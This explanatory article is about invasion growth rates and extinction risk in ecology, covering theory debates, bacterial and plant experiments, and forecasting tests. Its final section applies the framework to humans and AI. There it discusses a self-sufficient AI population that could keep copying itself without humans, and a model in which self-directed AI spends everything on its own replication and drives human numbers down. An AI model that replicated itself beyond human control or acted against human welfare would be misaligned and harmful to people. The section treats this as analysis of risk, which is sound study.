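A higher invasion growth rate often means a lower risk of extinction, but not always. The theorems on permanence assume infinitely large populations, but every real population is finite and eventually dies out. The sign of the invasion growth rate strongly affects how long that takes. Its size is a less reliable guide, because the risk also depends on how much growth varies and how many individuals there are.

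### Will a few founders establish?

Suppose each individual in a rare population gives birth at a rate of 1.1 per year and dies at a rate of 1.0 per year, independently of the others, so the invasion growth rate is 0.1 per year. A second population with a birth rate of 2.0 and a death rate of 1.9 has the same invasion growth rate, but a single founder starts a lasting population with probability 0.05, compared with 0.091 for the first population.

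To see why, let $b$ be the birth rate, $d$ the death rate and $Q$ the probability that a founder's line eventually dies out. The founder dies before reproducing with probability $d/(b+d)$. Otherwise it gives birth, and there are then two individuals whose lines must both die out. Therefore

$$Q = \frac{d}{b+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,Q^2$$

If $b$ exceeds $d$, the solution that applies is $Q = d/b$, which is 0.909 for the first population and 0.95 for the second. The second population has more births and more deaths for the same net growth, so it has more chances to die out before its numbers build up.

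A population with $X$ founders dies out only if all $X$ lines fail, so its chance of establishing is $1 - Q^X$. For a 95 per cent chance, the first population needs 32 founders and the second needs 59. This assumes that founders do not need each other. If they have to find mates, an Allee effect makes small groups even less likely to succeed.

In a steady environment, the size of the invasion growth rate affects the risk of extinction. If the first population's birth rate rises to 1.2, its invasion growth rate doubles to 0.2, and a single founder's chance of establishing a population rises from 9 to 17 per cent. Johnson and Hastings derive a rule of thumb for small groups, in which each founder increases the chance of establishment by about twice the invasion growth rate divided by the variance from individual births and deaths. That variance is $b + d$ in these examples.

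### Can persistence fall as the growth rate rises?

In a variable environment, a species' mean growth rate and the variance in its growth can increase together. Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020) therefore argued in *Mean growth rate when rare is not a reliable metric for persistence* that ecologists should stop using the size of the invasion growth rate to measure persistence. They simulated competing species under environmental fluctuations of different strengths and durations. Species with the same invasion growth rate had different chances of establishing and different expected times to extinction. In some cases, a species became more likely to die out as its invasion growth rate rose.

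One of their models was the lottery model, which Chesson and Warner introduced in 1981. Adult trees of two species fill a forest. Each year a fraction $\delta$ of the trees die, and seedlings take over the gaps in proportion to the seeds that each species produced. When a species is rare, its yearly growth factor is

$$1 - \delta + \delta s$$

where $s$ is its seed output per tree divided by its competitor's. However bad the year, the species loses no more than a fraction $\delta$ of its trees, whereas in a good year it can gain much more. Two species that are equally good on average can therefore both have positive invasion growth rates, which they would not have in a constant environment. This is an example of what ecologists call the storage effect.

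The table compares two such forests using formulas from Dean and Shnerb's *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution* (2020). Good and bad years are equally common.

| | Forest A | Forest B |
|---|---|---|
| Trees that die each year | 20% | 50% |
| Relative seed output, good and bad years | 1.35 and 0.74 | 1.82 and 0.55 |
| Growth factor when rare, good and bad years | 1.07 and 0.95 | 1.41 and 0.77 |
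| Invasion growth rate per year | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Chance of becoming common, from twice the density that counts as extinct | 94% | 50% |
| Effect of doubling the forest on the expected time to extinction | 16 times longer | 2 times longer |

A rare species in forest B has six times the invasion growth rate of a rare species in forest A, but it is much more likely to die out.

Dean and Shnerb explain this with the ratio $\mu/g$, where $\mu$ is the average growth factor minus 1 and $g$ is half the variance of that factor. The invasion growth rate is positive when the ratio is above 1, so both measures agree on whether a species can invade. But the chance of escaping extinction depends on the ratio. A species that starts at $c$ times the density that counts as extinct has a chance of about $1 - c^{-(\mu/g - 1)}$. In the lottery model, the ratio is roughly $1/\delta$, which is 5 in forest A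 and 2 in forest B. Stronger fluctuations raise $\mu$ and $g$ in the same proportion, so they increase the invasion growth rate without improving the species' chance of escaping extinction. These formulas hold only when yearly changes are fairly small.

A species' gains and losses are proportional to its numbers, so when few individuals are left, even a good year adds only a few more. A species that has become rare therefore tends to stay rare for a long time, an effect Dean and Shnerb call diffusive trapping.

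Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Comment on Pande et al. (2020)*, accepted these facts but thought Pande and colleagues had overstated their importance. They argued that the invasion growth rate matters because its sign determines how persistence changes with habitat size. If the rate is negative, the expected time to extinction rises only with the logarithm of population size. For example, a species declining at 0.03 per year takes about 230 years to fall from 1,000 individuals to one, and only twice as long to fall from a million. If the rate is positive, the expected time to extinction rises as a power of habitat size when environmental fluctuations cause most extinctions, and exponentially when demographic stochasticity does.

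Ellner and colleagues simulated the lottery model with one species producing slightly fewer seeds on average. With small fluctuations, that species had an invasion growth rate of −0.015 and soon died out. It persisted with larger fluctuations, when the rate was 0.06, and with still larger ones, when the rate was 0.39. But they doubted that the species was more secure at 0.39 than at 0.06. It recovered quickly from low numbers, but it also fell to low numbers faster and more often.

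Ellner and colleagues also defended the common practice of comparing invasion growth rates to measure what contributes to persistence, which Pande and colleagues had rejected. For example, to find out whether two warbler species coexist because they feed in different parts of a tree, Ellner and colleagues would begin by calculating each species' invasion growth rate with and without that difference. Replying in *Invasion growth rate and its relevance to persistence*, Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020) agreed that the sign of the invasion growth rate is important but questioned whether its size adds much once the sign is known.

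The two groups disagreed less than it may seem from their exchange. Pande and colleagues concentrated on models in which fluctuations keep the species together, so the same fluctuations affect both growth when rare and the risk of extinction. Their counterexamples do not apply to a steady environment, where a higher rate with the same variance always improves a founder's chances. Johnson and Hastings take a middle position, that the sign of the invasion growth rate matters more than its size, but the size is also relevant.

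### A formula with both mean and variance

Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022), in *Quantifying invasibility*, went on to calculate the chance of establishment directly. They consider a period during which the environment stays roughly constant before changing again. If a rare population has $n$ individuals, the mean and variance of the change in its numbers over that period are

$$\text{mean} = \mathcal{E}\,n \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = V_d\,n + V_e\,n^2$$

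Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average net growth per individual. The demographic variance $V_d$ comes from separate individuals' good and bad luck, which partly cancels out in a large group. The environmental variance $V_e$ comes from conditions that affect all individuals at once, so its effect doesn't cancel out and grows with $n^2$.

The simpler of their two formulas gives the chance $\Pi$ that $n$ founders reach a target of $n_f$ individuals before dying out:

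$$\Pi = \frac{1-(1+nR)^{Q}}{1-(1+n_f R)^{Q}} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{V_e}{V_d} \qquad\qquad Q = 1 - \frac{2\mathcal{E}}{V_e}$$

Here $Q$ is an exponent, not the extinction probability used earlier. As the environmental variance approaches zero, the formula becomes $1 - e^{-2\mathcal{E}n/V_d}$ for a large target. Setting $V_d = b + d$ again gives 0.091 and 0.05 for single founders in the two birth–death examples.

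A third population has the same demographic variance as the first, 2.1, but lives in a variable environment. Its average growth and environmental variance are both 0.2. Subtracting half the environmental variance from the average growth gives a long-run rate of about 0.1, as in the other two populations. The target is 1,000 individuals.

| Founders | Births 1.1, deaths 1.0 | Births 2.0, deaths 1.9 | Variable environment |
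|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 40% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 84% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 91% |

Extra founders help less in the variable environment because they all go through the same bad years. A group of a hundred founders is almost certain to establish in the steady environments but still fails about one time in eleven in the variable one.

Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb tested their formulas on simulated populations. They used three models: the lottery model, a version of it with continuous births and deaths, and a model of trees and saplings with measured recruitment rates for two tropical species. For each, they estimated the means and variances from simulated population records and compared the predicted chance of establishment with the simulated one. The simpler formula was accurate only when average growth and environmental variation were both small, while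 a more complicated one agreed with the simulations over a much wider range. The simpler formula can still be better when the records contain only small populations, because its parameters are easier to estimate.

Neither formula applies if the environment changes more slowly than the invader establishes. In that case, an ecologist can calculate the chance separately for each kind of environment and take a weighted average.

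The two kinds of variance are equally important when the population has $V_d/V_e$ individuals, which is about 10 in the third example. In a variable environment, the sign of the invasion growth rate alone predicts success only if the population is many times larger than $V_d/V_e$ and still far below the target.

Demographic stochasticity can also distort measurements of the invasion growth rate. In a population of $n$ individuals, the average change in the logarithm of population size is lower than the true invasion growth rate by about $V_d/(2n)$, where $V_d$ is the demographic variance. With 10 individuals and a demographic variance of 2.1, the difference is 0.105, so an ecologist would measure a true rate of 0.1 as −0.005 and get the sign wrong. The average change in the number of individuals does not have this bias.

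Real records are often too short to estimate three quantities well, and counting errors make the environment look more variable than it is. Pande and colleagues suggest that typical numbers of offspring in good and bad years may be enough for a rough estimate. Ellner and colleagues are less optimistic about estimating extinction times, because extinction risk depends on the whole distribution of offspring numbers, while average seed output can be enough to calculate an invasion growth rate.

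### How long will both species persist?

Once both species are established, the chance of losing one of them depends heavily on their usual population sizes. Schreiber, Levine and colleagues studied this in *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world?* (2023), using data on 90 pairs from 18 species of annual plants in California. Field workers had sown individual plants among different densities of competitors and counted the seeds they produced. Schreiber and colleagues used the results in two versions of a competition model, one with continuous densities and one in which each plant leaves a random whole number of offspring. They kept the environment constant to isolate the effect of demographic stochasticity.

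For each pair, they calculated the average time until at least one species died out, counting from when the two had lived together long enough that starting conditions no longer mattered. They ran each simulation for 10 million years. Whenever a species died out, the program returned the community to a randomly chosen earlier state. If an extinction occurred in one year out of 5,000, for instance, the expected coexistence time was 5,000 years.

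The version with continuous densities predicted that eight pairs would coexist and that one species would exclude the other in the remaining 82. In the version with whole individuals, most of those 82 pairs coexisted for less than five years, and a larger habitat made little difference. For the eight pairs predicted to coexist, expected coexistence times rose exponentially with habitat size. Schreiber and colleagues report that ten individuals of the less common species were enough for more than 1,000 years of coexistence.

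This is surprisingly long for such a small population. Ten plants that are just replacing themselves leave ten offspring on average, so in this model the chance that they leave none is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000 each year. The calculation works only if the species multiplies fast enough when rare to return quickly to ten after a poor year. A slow-growing species would spend longer at three or four individuals, where the risk of extinction is far greater.

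Schreiber and colleagues then asked which features of the continuous model predicted coexistence times. One of the eight pairs never lost a species in 10 million simulated years, so they compared the other seven in a small habitat. The lower of the two invasion growth rates explained 60 per cent of the variation in coexistence times, and the smaller of the two equilibrium populations explained 34 per cent. In 1,000 randomly generated pairs, the lower invasion growth rate explained 82 per cent of the variation.

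The invasion growth rates and equilibrium populations of both species together explained over 99 per cent of the variation. To show this, Schreiber and colleagues simulated each species on its own, using its invasion growth rate as its growth rate at low density and its equilibrium population as its carrying capacity. If the two species would last $P_1$ and $P_2$ years on average, they coexist for about $P_1P_2/(P_1+P_2)$ years. For example, species with expected times of 1,000 and 9,000 years coexist for about 900 years, so the more vulnerable species largely determines how long the pair lasts.

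In two of the seven pairs, making the species less evenly matched sometimes lengthened their coexistence, although it lowered the weaker competitor's invasion growth rate. In both pairs, the stronger competitor was the rarer species and the more likely to go extinct. Increasing its advantage raised its numbers, which protected it from extinction.

These are comparisons between models, not forecasts. Schreiber and colleagues left out bad years and disasters, and say that checking their extinction times in nature would probably take hundreds or thousands of generations. Johnson and Hastings doubt that anyone can estimate extinction times accurately enough to be useful, because growth rates measured today will not stay the same for centuries and catastrophes are hard to predict from short records. In one database, only 3 to 5 per cent of animal populations had suffered a catastrophe, but the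 proportion was higher among those with longer records. The 1,000-year figure is best taken to mean that accidents to individuals alone are unlikely to end coexistence soon.

### When do sign, size and variance matter?

If a species has died out locally but immigrants keep arriving, the sign of its invasion growth rate largely determines whether it will return. When the rate is negative, every small group of immigrants is very likely to fail. A positive rate gives each group some chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. For fifty single founders from the population with births of 2.0 and deaths of 1.9, that chance is 92 per cent. How long the species takes to return depends on how often immigrants arrive, which ecologists seldom know.

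In a variable environment, the chance of establishing also depends on whether the immigrants arrive together. In the third example above, 50 founders have an 84 per cent chance of establishing if they arrive in one group, and about a 99 per cent chance if they arrive one at a time, in years with unrelated conditions.

When a dozen animals are released only once, the size of the invasion growth rate and both kinds of variance matter. The same is true when an established population has to recover from a disaster, with the survivors as the founders. Losing 99 per cent of a population leaves 100 individuals if it started at 10,000, but only 5 if it started at 500. With a per-capita birth rate of 1.1 and death rate of 1.0, the 100 survivors are almost certain to rebuild the population, while the 5 have a 38 per cent chance.

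A population with a lower invasion growth rate also remains in danger for longer. Growing from 5 individuals to 500 takes about 46 years at a rate of 0.1 per year and 230 years at 0.02, which leaves much more time for another disaster. A higher rate is therefore usually safer, unless it comes with much larger swings in growth, as in forest B.

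## How is the test carried out on living organisms, and what has it shown?

Ecologists can find an invasion growth rate in two ways. They can put a few individuals into an established population and count them over time. Or they can measure how individuals fare among different numbers of neighbours, fit a population model to the results and calculate the rate from the model. Clark and colleagues note that most studies use the second method. The first is more direct, but it suits small organisms that breed fast. *Signs of stabilisation and stable coexistence* (Broekman, Muller-Landau and colleagues, 2019) lists successful invasion experiments on algae, bacteria, yeast and amphipods (small crustaceans).

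Even with microbes, few researchers have done the full test. Orr, Armitage and Letten, in *Coexistence theory for microbial ecology, and vice versa*, searched more than 2,000 records and found 12 studies that applied this theory to microbes, nine of which used mutual invasion experiments. They also cite an earlier review of 49 studies that measured niche overlap and fitness ratios; 39 were about plants and six about microbes.

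### Counting the invaders

An invasion experiment requires at least two counts of the invaders. If 50 become 200 in a week, their growth rate is $\ln(200/50)/7$, or about 0.2 per day. This is an invasion growth rate only if the resident has settled and the invaders stay too rare to affect it.

A resident population that is still growing competes less strongly than it will once it stops growing, so adding the invader too early can reverse the sign of the measured invasion growth rate. In the Lotka–Volterra example of founder control, a few individuals of species 1 decline at 0.04 per year among 800 residents of species 2. If an ecologist added them when only 400 residents were present, they would at first increase at 0.08 per year.

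Keeping the invaders rare is also hard. In *Coevolution of competing Callosobruchus species does not stabilize coexistence*, the researchers started each test by swapping four infested beans, about 15 per cent of the total, between populations of two seed beetles, then counted the adults for three generations. At 15 per cent, the invaders may already be crowding each other and weakening the resident. A species with an Allee effect could also pass the test at that density but fail at 1 per cent.

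Starting from several densities helps to detect such thresholds. *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners* includes a test of two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, in which the slower-growing strain started at five frequencies, as low as 0.6 per cent. It declined from all five, so the faster strain excludes it in that environment.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a successful invasion. *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria* tested pairs of strains by putting them on agar in very unequal numbers, then collecting the spores to start the next round. A strain had invaded if it increased to at least 1 per cent of the total after three rounds. This happened in 31 per cent of the competitions, and the invader had usually replaced almost all of the residents within one or two rounds. Only seven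 pairs could invade each other, and six of these included the same strain, the only one identified as belonging to a separate genus. This fits the idea that less similar species coexist more easily, but one strain is weak evidence for it.

### A five-species bacterial community

In *Characterizing a stable five-species microbial community for use in experimental evolution*, Castledine, Pennycook and colleagues (2024) put the same 46 strains of soil bacteria into 48 cultures. After 13 weeks, all 48 had converged on a similar mix of about five species. The researchers took five species from one culture and tested whether each could invade every possible mixture of the others. They tested each of the 75 combinations (15 mixtures for each of the five species) six times.

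They put the residents and the invader into fresh food together, with the invader 100 times rarer, and estimated their numbers a week later by growing colonies on plates. From these counts they calculated a relative invader growth rate:

$$\frac{\ln(\text{final invaders}/\text{initial invaders})}{\ln(\text{final residents}/\text{initial residents})}$$

When the residents are growing, a value above 1 means that the invader is multiplying faster than they are. The values ranged from 1.12 to 4.34. If the residents tripled, an invader with a value of 1.12 would multiply by 3.4 and go from 1 per cent of the residents' number to 1.14 per cent. An invader with a value of 4.34 would multiply by 118 and go from 1 per cent to 39 per cent.

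Species invaded successfully in 71 of the 75 combinations, meaning that the relative rate was significantly above 1. In the other four the average was also above 1, but the replicates varied too much to rule out chance. Three of these four were invasions by *Achromobacter*, including its invasion of all four other species together.

The relative rate is not quite an invasion growth rate, because a settled resident has an average growth rate of zero and these residents were growing. The invasion growth rate can be calculated from the relative rate if the experimenter moves 1 per cent of a culture to fresh food every week and the residents have settled into that routine. The residents then multiply 100-fold between transfers, just enough to replace what they lose at each transfer. An invader with a relative rate of $w$ multiplies by $100^w$ in the same time, so its invasion growth rate is $(w-1)\ln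 100$ per week. Even an invader with a relative rate of 1.12 would increase by 74 per cent a week.

However, Castledine and colleagues had mixed the residents in equal parts from separate cultures just before each test, so neither their total number nor their proportions had settled. They acknowledge that such cultures never reach a measurable equilibrium, and Orr and colleagues call them inappropriate for mutual invasion tests. The 71 successes therefore show that the species do well when rare during a week of growth. This is weaker evidence of stable coexistence than 71 positive invasion growth rates would be.

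### Several invaders at once

An antibiotic or a drought may make several species rare at the same time, and they must then recover together. Castledine, Padfield and Buckling (2025), in *Estimates of microbial community stability using relative invader growth rates are robust*, used the same five bacteria to test whether invading together changes the result. Each culture contained all five species, with one to three as residents and the rest as invaders. In 56 of the 70 combinations of invader and residents, the invader's relative growth rate was significantly above 1. When each invader had been introduced to the same residents without other invaders, 67 of the 70 invasions had succeeded.

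*Stenotrophomonas* accounted for 10 of the 14 failures. When it invaded a culture of *Pseudomonas* alone, its relative rate was 2.74, but it was only 1.12 with three other invaders present. Its average rate was below 1 in three of these failures. In the other seven, it was above 1 but too variable to count as a success, so the experiment does not show that *Stenotrophomonas* would disappear in all ten cases.

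*Stenotrophomonas* may have done worse alongside other invaders partly because the researchers kept the total number of invading cells the same, so each species in a group of four started with a quarter as many cells as a lone invader. Faster-growing invaders may also have used up the food first. But that would affect other species too, and earlier tests had not found *Stenotrophomonas* unusually sensitive to competition. Castledine and colleagues could not explain the result. *Ochrobactrum*, by contrast, usually did better with other invaders present.

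A species' relative rate when it invaded alone poorly predicted its relative rate when it invaded with others. A species whose rate was higher by 1 when alone had a rate only about 0.16 higher, on average, when invading with others. An ecologist could use the single invasions to predict whether most of these species would recover together, but not how fast.

### Fitting a model

The second route does not require a settled resident or a rare invader, because the researcher calculates what would happen in that situation. Suppose an ecologist grows species 1 among different numbers of both species and finds that its yearly per-capita growth rate is

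$$0.2 - 0.0002\,N_1 - 0.00018\,N_2$$

The first number is the uncrowded growth rate. Dividing it by the second gives a carrying capacity of 1,000, and dividing the third by the second gives a competition coefficient of 0.9. If species 2 settles at 800 on its own in a similar experiment, the invasion growth rate of species 1 is $0.2 - 0.00018 \times 800$, or 0.056 per year.

Broekman and colleagues describe a study of this kind by Chung and Rudgers, who grew two dryland grasses at 15 combinations of densities, with and without the microbes that live around their roots. The model gave both grasses positive invasion growth rates when the microbes were present, but one grass could not invade without them. The method also works for organisms that live too long for an invasion experiment. Adler and colleagues estimated how neighbours affected survival, growth and recruitment in four plant species,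 then simulated each species' return from rarity and found that all four could invade.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the equation, which often has to describe densities that nobody has observed. Armitage (2024) raises this problem in a critique of a plant study by Van Dyke and colleagues. Two models gave different equilibria, and nobody knows which is more realistic because the researchers had not measured competition near either equilibrium.

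Errors also multiply as species are added, because ten species have 100 competition coefficients to estimate, including each species' effect on itself. Broekman and colleagues warn that a single bad estimate can create a "superspecies" that excludes all the others in the model. Orr and colleagues point out that most studies of plants and animals last only one generation, so their predictions go unchecked.

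### Two annual plants in one habitat

The study of corn salad and its native relative, sea blush (*Plectritis congesta*), shows how much can depend on these details. For *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, the researchers grew single plants in outdoor pots with 0, 4, 10 or 20 neighbours of one species or the other. They watered some pots generously and kept others drier, and counted every seed that the central plants produced. They then fitted a model in which each added neighbour reduces seed production by less than the one before. In that model, the yearly growth factor of a rare species $j$ among residents of species $i$ is

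$$\frac{\lambda_j}{1 + \alpha_{ji}(\lambda_i - 1)/\alpha_{ii}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of seeds from a plant with no neighbours, $\alpha_{ji}$ measures how strongly each neighbour of species $i$ reduces the seed production of species $j$, and $\alpha_{ii}$ measures the same effect on species $i$ itself. The invader increases if the factor is above 1. The table gives the estimates with their standard errors.

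| Invader | Wet pots | Dry pots |
|---|---|---|
| Sea blush | 2.08 ± 0.77 | 1.43 ± 0.29 |
| Corn salad | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 0.99 ± 0.17 |

Sea blush can invade in both treatments and corn salad in neither, so the test predicts exclusion even though the two share a habitat.

The prediction is least certain for the dry treatment, which matters most because its pots were about as moist as the average field site, while the wet pots were wetter. The dry estimate of 0.99 is too close to 1 to show whether corn salad would increase or decline. The formula also relies on a large extrapolation, since in the wet treatment it implies that resident sea blush settles at $(\lambda_i-1)/\alpha_{ii}$, or about 1,050 plants per pot, over 50 times the highest density in the experiment. The researchers had chosen their densities to match those in the field, so something other than competition between these two species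 probably keeps wild populations much sparser. They suggest that large introduced grasses may leave little space for seeds to germinate.

The field surveys support the idea that sea blush is the stronger competitor. Corn salad was scarcer where sea blush was common, even in plots of a tenth of a square metre, and its estimated seed production was lower among dense sea blush. But sea blush produced fewer seeds on shallow soil, while soil depth made no clear difference to corn salad. Corn salad may therefore survive in shallow or dry patches and spread from there. Testing this would require measuring how far the seeds travel.

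Such mismatches are common. Broekman and colleagues cite a study of 18 plant species that live in the same landscape, in which Kraft and colleagues found that only 12 of 102 pairs met the conditions for stable coexistence. Some of the other pairs may co-occur without coexisting stably, and others may persist with help from other species. Errors in the fitted models could also explain some of the mismatches.

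### Why density dependence is not enough

Many ecologists have looked for simpler evidence of coexistence, such as negative density dependence, in which individuals do worse when their own species is more crowded. Harms and colleagues found it in seedling emergence for all 53 plant species they studied in one tropical forest. In a competition model, two species cannot coexist unless each limits itself in this way. But Broekman and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from self-limitation alone how either species would do among its competitors.

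A more informative approach is to check whether individuals suffer more from neighbours of their own species than from those of the other. Broekman and colleagues show that even this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence. The table gives two of their Lotka–Volterra examples, with the densities rescaled.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying capacities of species 1 and 2 | 1,000 and 500 | 1,000 and 600 |
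| Effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, in individuals of species 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Effect of one individual of species 1 on species 2, in individuals of species 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Outcome | Species 1 excludes species 2 | Both persist |

In example A, each species suffers more from one of its own members than from one member of the other species. But species 2 cannot invade, because the 1,000 residents of species 1 affect it as much as 600 of its own individuals would, and its carrying capacity is only 500. In example B, species 1 suffers more from a member of species 2 than from one of its own, but it can invade because the 600 residents are equivalent to only 800 of its own individuals, which is below its carrying capacity. Invasion therefore depends on how many residents there are as well as how much each one harms the invader.

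Experiments that vary the proportions of two species but keep their total number fixed have a similar weakness. A species may grow well at a low proportion only because the total is low. Its growth rate at a low proportion equals its invasion growth rate only if the total matches the resident's carrying capacity.

Most of these studies also measure only one stage of life, such as seedling survival. Crowding might kill half of a tree's seedlings and leave the number of adults unchanged if the survivors then grow better. Evidence of density dependence still makes coexistence more likely, provided that crowding doesn't help the species at some other stage. Ecologists can often get more from the same data by fitting a full model, which gives competition coefficients and hence invasion growth rates.

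### Do species persist as predicted?

Few researchers have compared predictions from invasion growth rates with what happened many generations later. Castledine, Pennycook and colleagues kept 12 cultures of their five bacteria for 60 weeks, or at least 400 generations, moving 1 per cent of each culture to fresh food every week. At the end, all 12 cultures still contained all five species. A species that declined by 10 per cent a week would have fallen to about 0.2 per cent of its starting number, so any decline must have been slow. Even *Achromobacter* persisted, although its ability to invade the other four had been uncertain. The test was not very demanding, because these species had already survived 13 weeks of competition with dozens of others.

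In *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, Terry (2024) tried to predict when a species would die out. Terry kept 240 small populations of a fruit fly from cool highlands for ten generations and added a few flies of a heat-tolerant lowland species to half of them. The temperature started at 24 °C and rose by an average of 0.4 °C per generation. According to a model fitted to the counts, the lowland fly would exclude the highland fly at about 26.7 °C, which the steadily warmed populations reached in generation 8.

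With steady warming and the competitor present, the highland flies died out in generation 6 on average, and the middle two thirds of populations died out between about generations 4 and 9. At the average point of extinction, the temperature was still one at which the model predicted coexistence. When the temperature also fluctuated, the prediction was closer, at 6.6 generations compared with the observed 5.8.

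Early extinctions are unsurprising because surviving vials held only about 20 females on average. Chance could eliminate a population that small while its invasion growth rate was still positive, and no flies could arrive from elsewhere to replace it. The test was also partly circular, because Terry used the same counts to fit the model and to test it. Fitting the model without the populations used for the main comparison raised the predicted temperature to 27.4 °C, further from the observed temperature.

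Simulating the populations directly gave a better average forecast of the time to extinction, 6.3 generations under steady warming. But the simulations showed almost no effect of the competitor, which in the experiment brought extinction forward by about a generation and a half. The invasion analysis was less accurate about the timing but did identify competition as a cause. Terry describes multigenerational tests like this one as rare and considers the controlled conditions close to a best case for accuracy.

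### What a sound estimate requires

In an invasion experiment, the residents need to grow alone until their numbers stop trending up or down. Orr and colleagues recommend a chemostat, a vessel that continuously supplies food and removes cells, or very frequent transfers to fresh food. Researchers who fit a model instead should include some measurements near the density at which the resident settles.

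With bacteria, it is easy to keep the invaders rare but numerous enough that chance deaths don't matter. In the experiments with one invading species, about 160,000 invaders were outnumbered 100 to 1. In a plot of 500 plants, the same ratio would leave five invaders, so a botanist would need many plots. Fast invaders also have to be counted early, because one that reaches 39 per cent of the residents' number within a week is no longer rare, and its average growth rate over that week may differ from its rate at the start.

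Experiments often have too few replicates. In the 12 microbial studies that Orr and colleagues found, the median was three, because researchers had used their extra cultures to test more species or conditions. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the standard error for corn salad in dry pots from 0.17 to 0.05 would take about 12 times as many plants. Clark and colleagues warn that ratios such as the relative invader growth rate can become very unstable when measurement errors are large compared with the quantities measured.

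Using more pots does not make up for running an experiment for too few years, because all the pots in one summer share the same weather. Clark and colleagues report that estimated invasion growth rates vary greatly and unpredictably between environments, so a species that fails to invade in one experiment might succeed under other conditions. Estimating long-run growth therefore requires measurements across the range of conditions the species usually meets. The researcher should also keep counting after the invader becomes common, in case it later collapses as the biennials did.

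Microbes make such long records practical. Orr and colleagues mention a study that followed single-celled organisms called ciliates for 70 generations, which would have taken 70 years with annual plants. However, microbes may evolve during the experiment and change how they compete.

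## What would the test mean for humans and an established AI population?

Mutual invasibility between humans and AI would require each population to grow from small numbers while the other is established. AI has already done something like this, since AI systems have gone from none to very many in a world of humans, although only because people kept building them. Nobody has observed a small human population growing in a world of established AI, and what that would mean depends on what counts as an AI individual, an established AI population and a small human one.

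### Individuals, residents and rarity

The individual in a human population is a person, but theorists have proposed at least two units for AI. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) define an "AI instance" as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so population size measures computing power rather than the number of systems in use. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count active systems. A controller and the subagents it directs are one individual if they act as one system, and copying a model does not increase the population until another active system is running.

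The two definitions can give very different population counts. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent needed as much computing power as one reference copy, they were about 10,000 individuals by the first definition. By the second, they might have been only one, if they all acted as a single system. Growth rates can differ too. If engineers make models twice as efficient and run twice as many on the same computers, the second count doubles while the first stays the same. The first definition is probably more useful for studying competition with humans, because AI's use of electricity and materials depends more on the amount of computing than on how many systems share it.

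An established AI population would have to persist without the humans whose growth is being tested. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR described a milestone that fits this requirement, a "self-sufficient" AI population that, together with its chips, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thinks today's AI clearly lacks the necessary abilities, but that such a population is more likely than not within ten years.

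Others expect it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He emphasized that robots have poor hands and need frequent repair, and that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra thinks that robots' limited intelligence holds them back more than their bodies do, and that capable AI could relearn missing skills by trial and error.

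Even a self-sufficient AI population might not be a settled resident, because it might keep expanding until it reached physical limits. Conditions for humans could change throughout the expansion.

"Small" is also ambiguous, because it can mean few relative to the resident population or few in absolute terms. Eight billion people would be rare beside eight trillion AI instances, but there would be too many of them for chance deaths to threaten the population. A few hundred people would be rare in both senses. An invader must also be too rare to affect the resident noticeably. People who own or repair the computers that AI runs on might affect it noticeably even if there were very few of them, in which case they would not qualify as an invader.

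### Human growth when AI is abundant

Lo and Zhao distinguish two kinds of AI behaviour. An aligned instance spends some of its resources on a service to humans, such as public-health work, and a self-directed one spends everything on its own replication. These terms describe what the systems do, not what goals they have. The aligned share, $f$, is the fraction of AI activity that benefits humans. In simpler notation than Lo and Zhao's, the human growth rate per generation of 25 to 30 years is

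$$g + L(\nu)\,[\,f b - (1-f)h\,]$$

Here $g$ is the human population's growth rate without AI, $b$ is the benefit of aligned activity and $h$ is the harm from self-directed activity. Exposure, $L(\nu)$, measures how strongly AI affects human growth. It is zero without AI and rises with $\nu$, the number of AI instances per human.

As AI becomes more and more abundant, exposure approaches a limit $L$. Humans then grow if $g + L[fb - (1-f)h]$ is positive, which rearranges to

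$$f > \frac{h - g/L}{b + h}$$

With $g = 0.1$, $L = 1$ and $b = h = 0.5$, the required aligned share is 0.4. The table gives human growth rates per generation for these values.

| Aligned share | No AI | Exposure of 0.5 | AI very abundant (exposure of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.025 | −0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

With an aligned share of 0.35, humans still increase at moderate exposure to AI but decline once AI is abundant. Human growth today would therefore be a poor guide to human growth among a much larger AI population, even if AI's behaviour never changed.

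The last column resembles an invasion growth rate because it describes humans when they are extremely rare relative to AI. Lo and Zhao do not use it that way, and it differs from a standard invasion growth rate because AI grows without bound in this case, so AI never becomes a settled resident with an average growth rate of zero. The human growth rate still converges, because it depends only on the ratio of AI to humans and exposure levels off as that ratio rises. The equation also ignores crowding among humans, so their absolute number does not affect their growth rate.

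Suppose the aligned share stays fixed and AI can outgrow humans without their help. Lo and Zhao prove that both populations grow without bound if the share is above the required level, and that human numbers fall towards zero if it is below. The sign of the growth rate is therefore enough to predict the outcome in this version of the model, as it is for Lotka–Volterra competitors.

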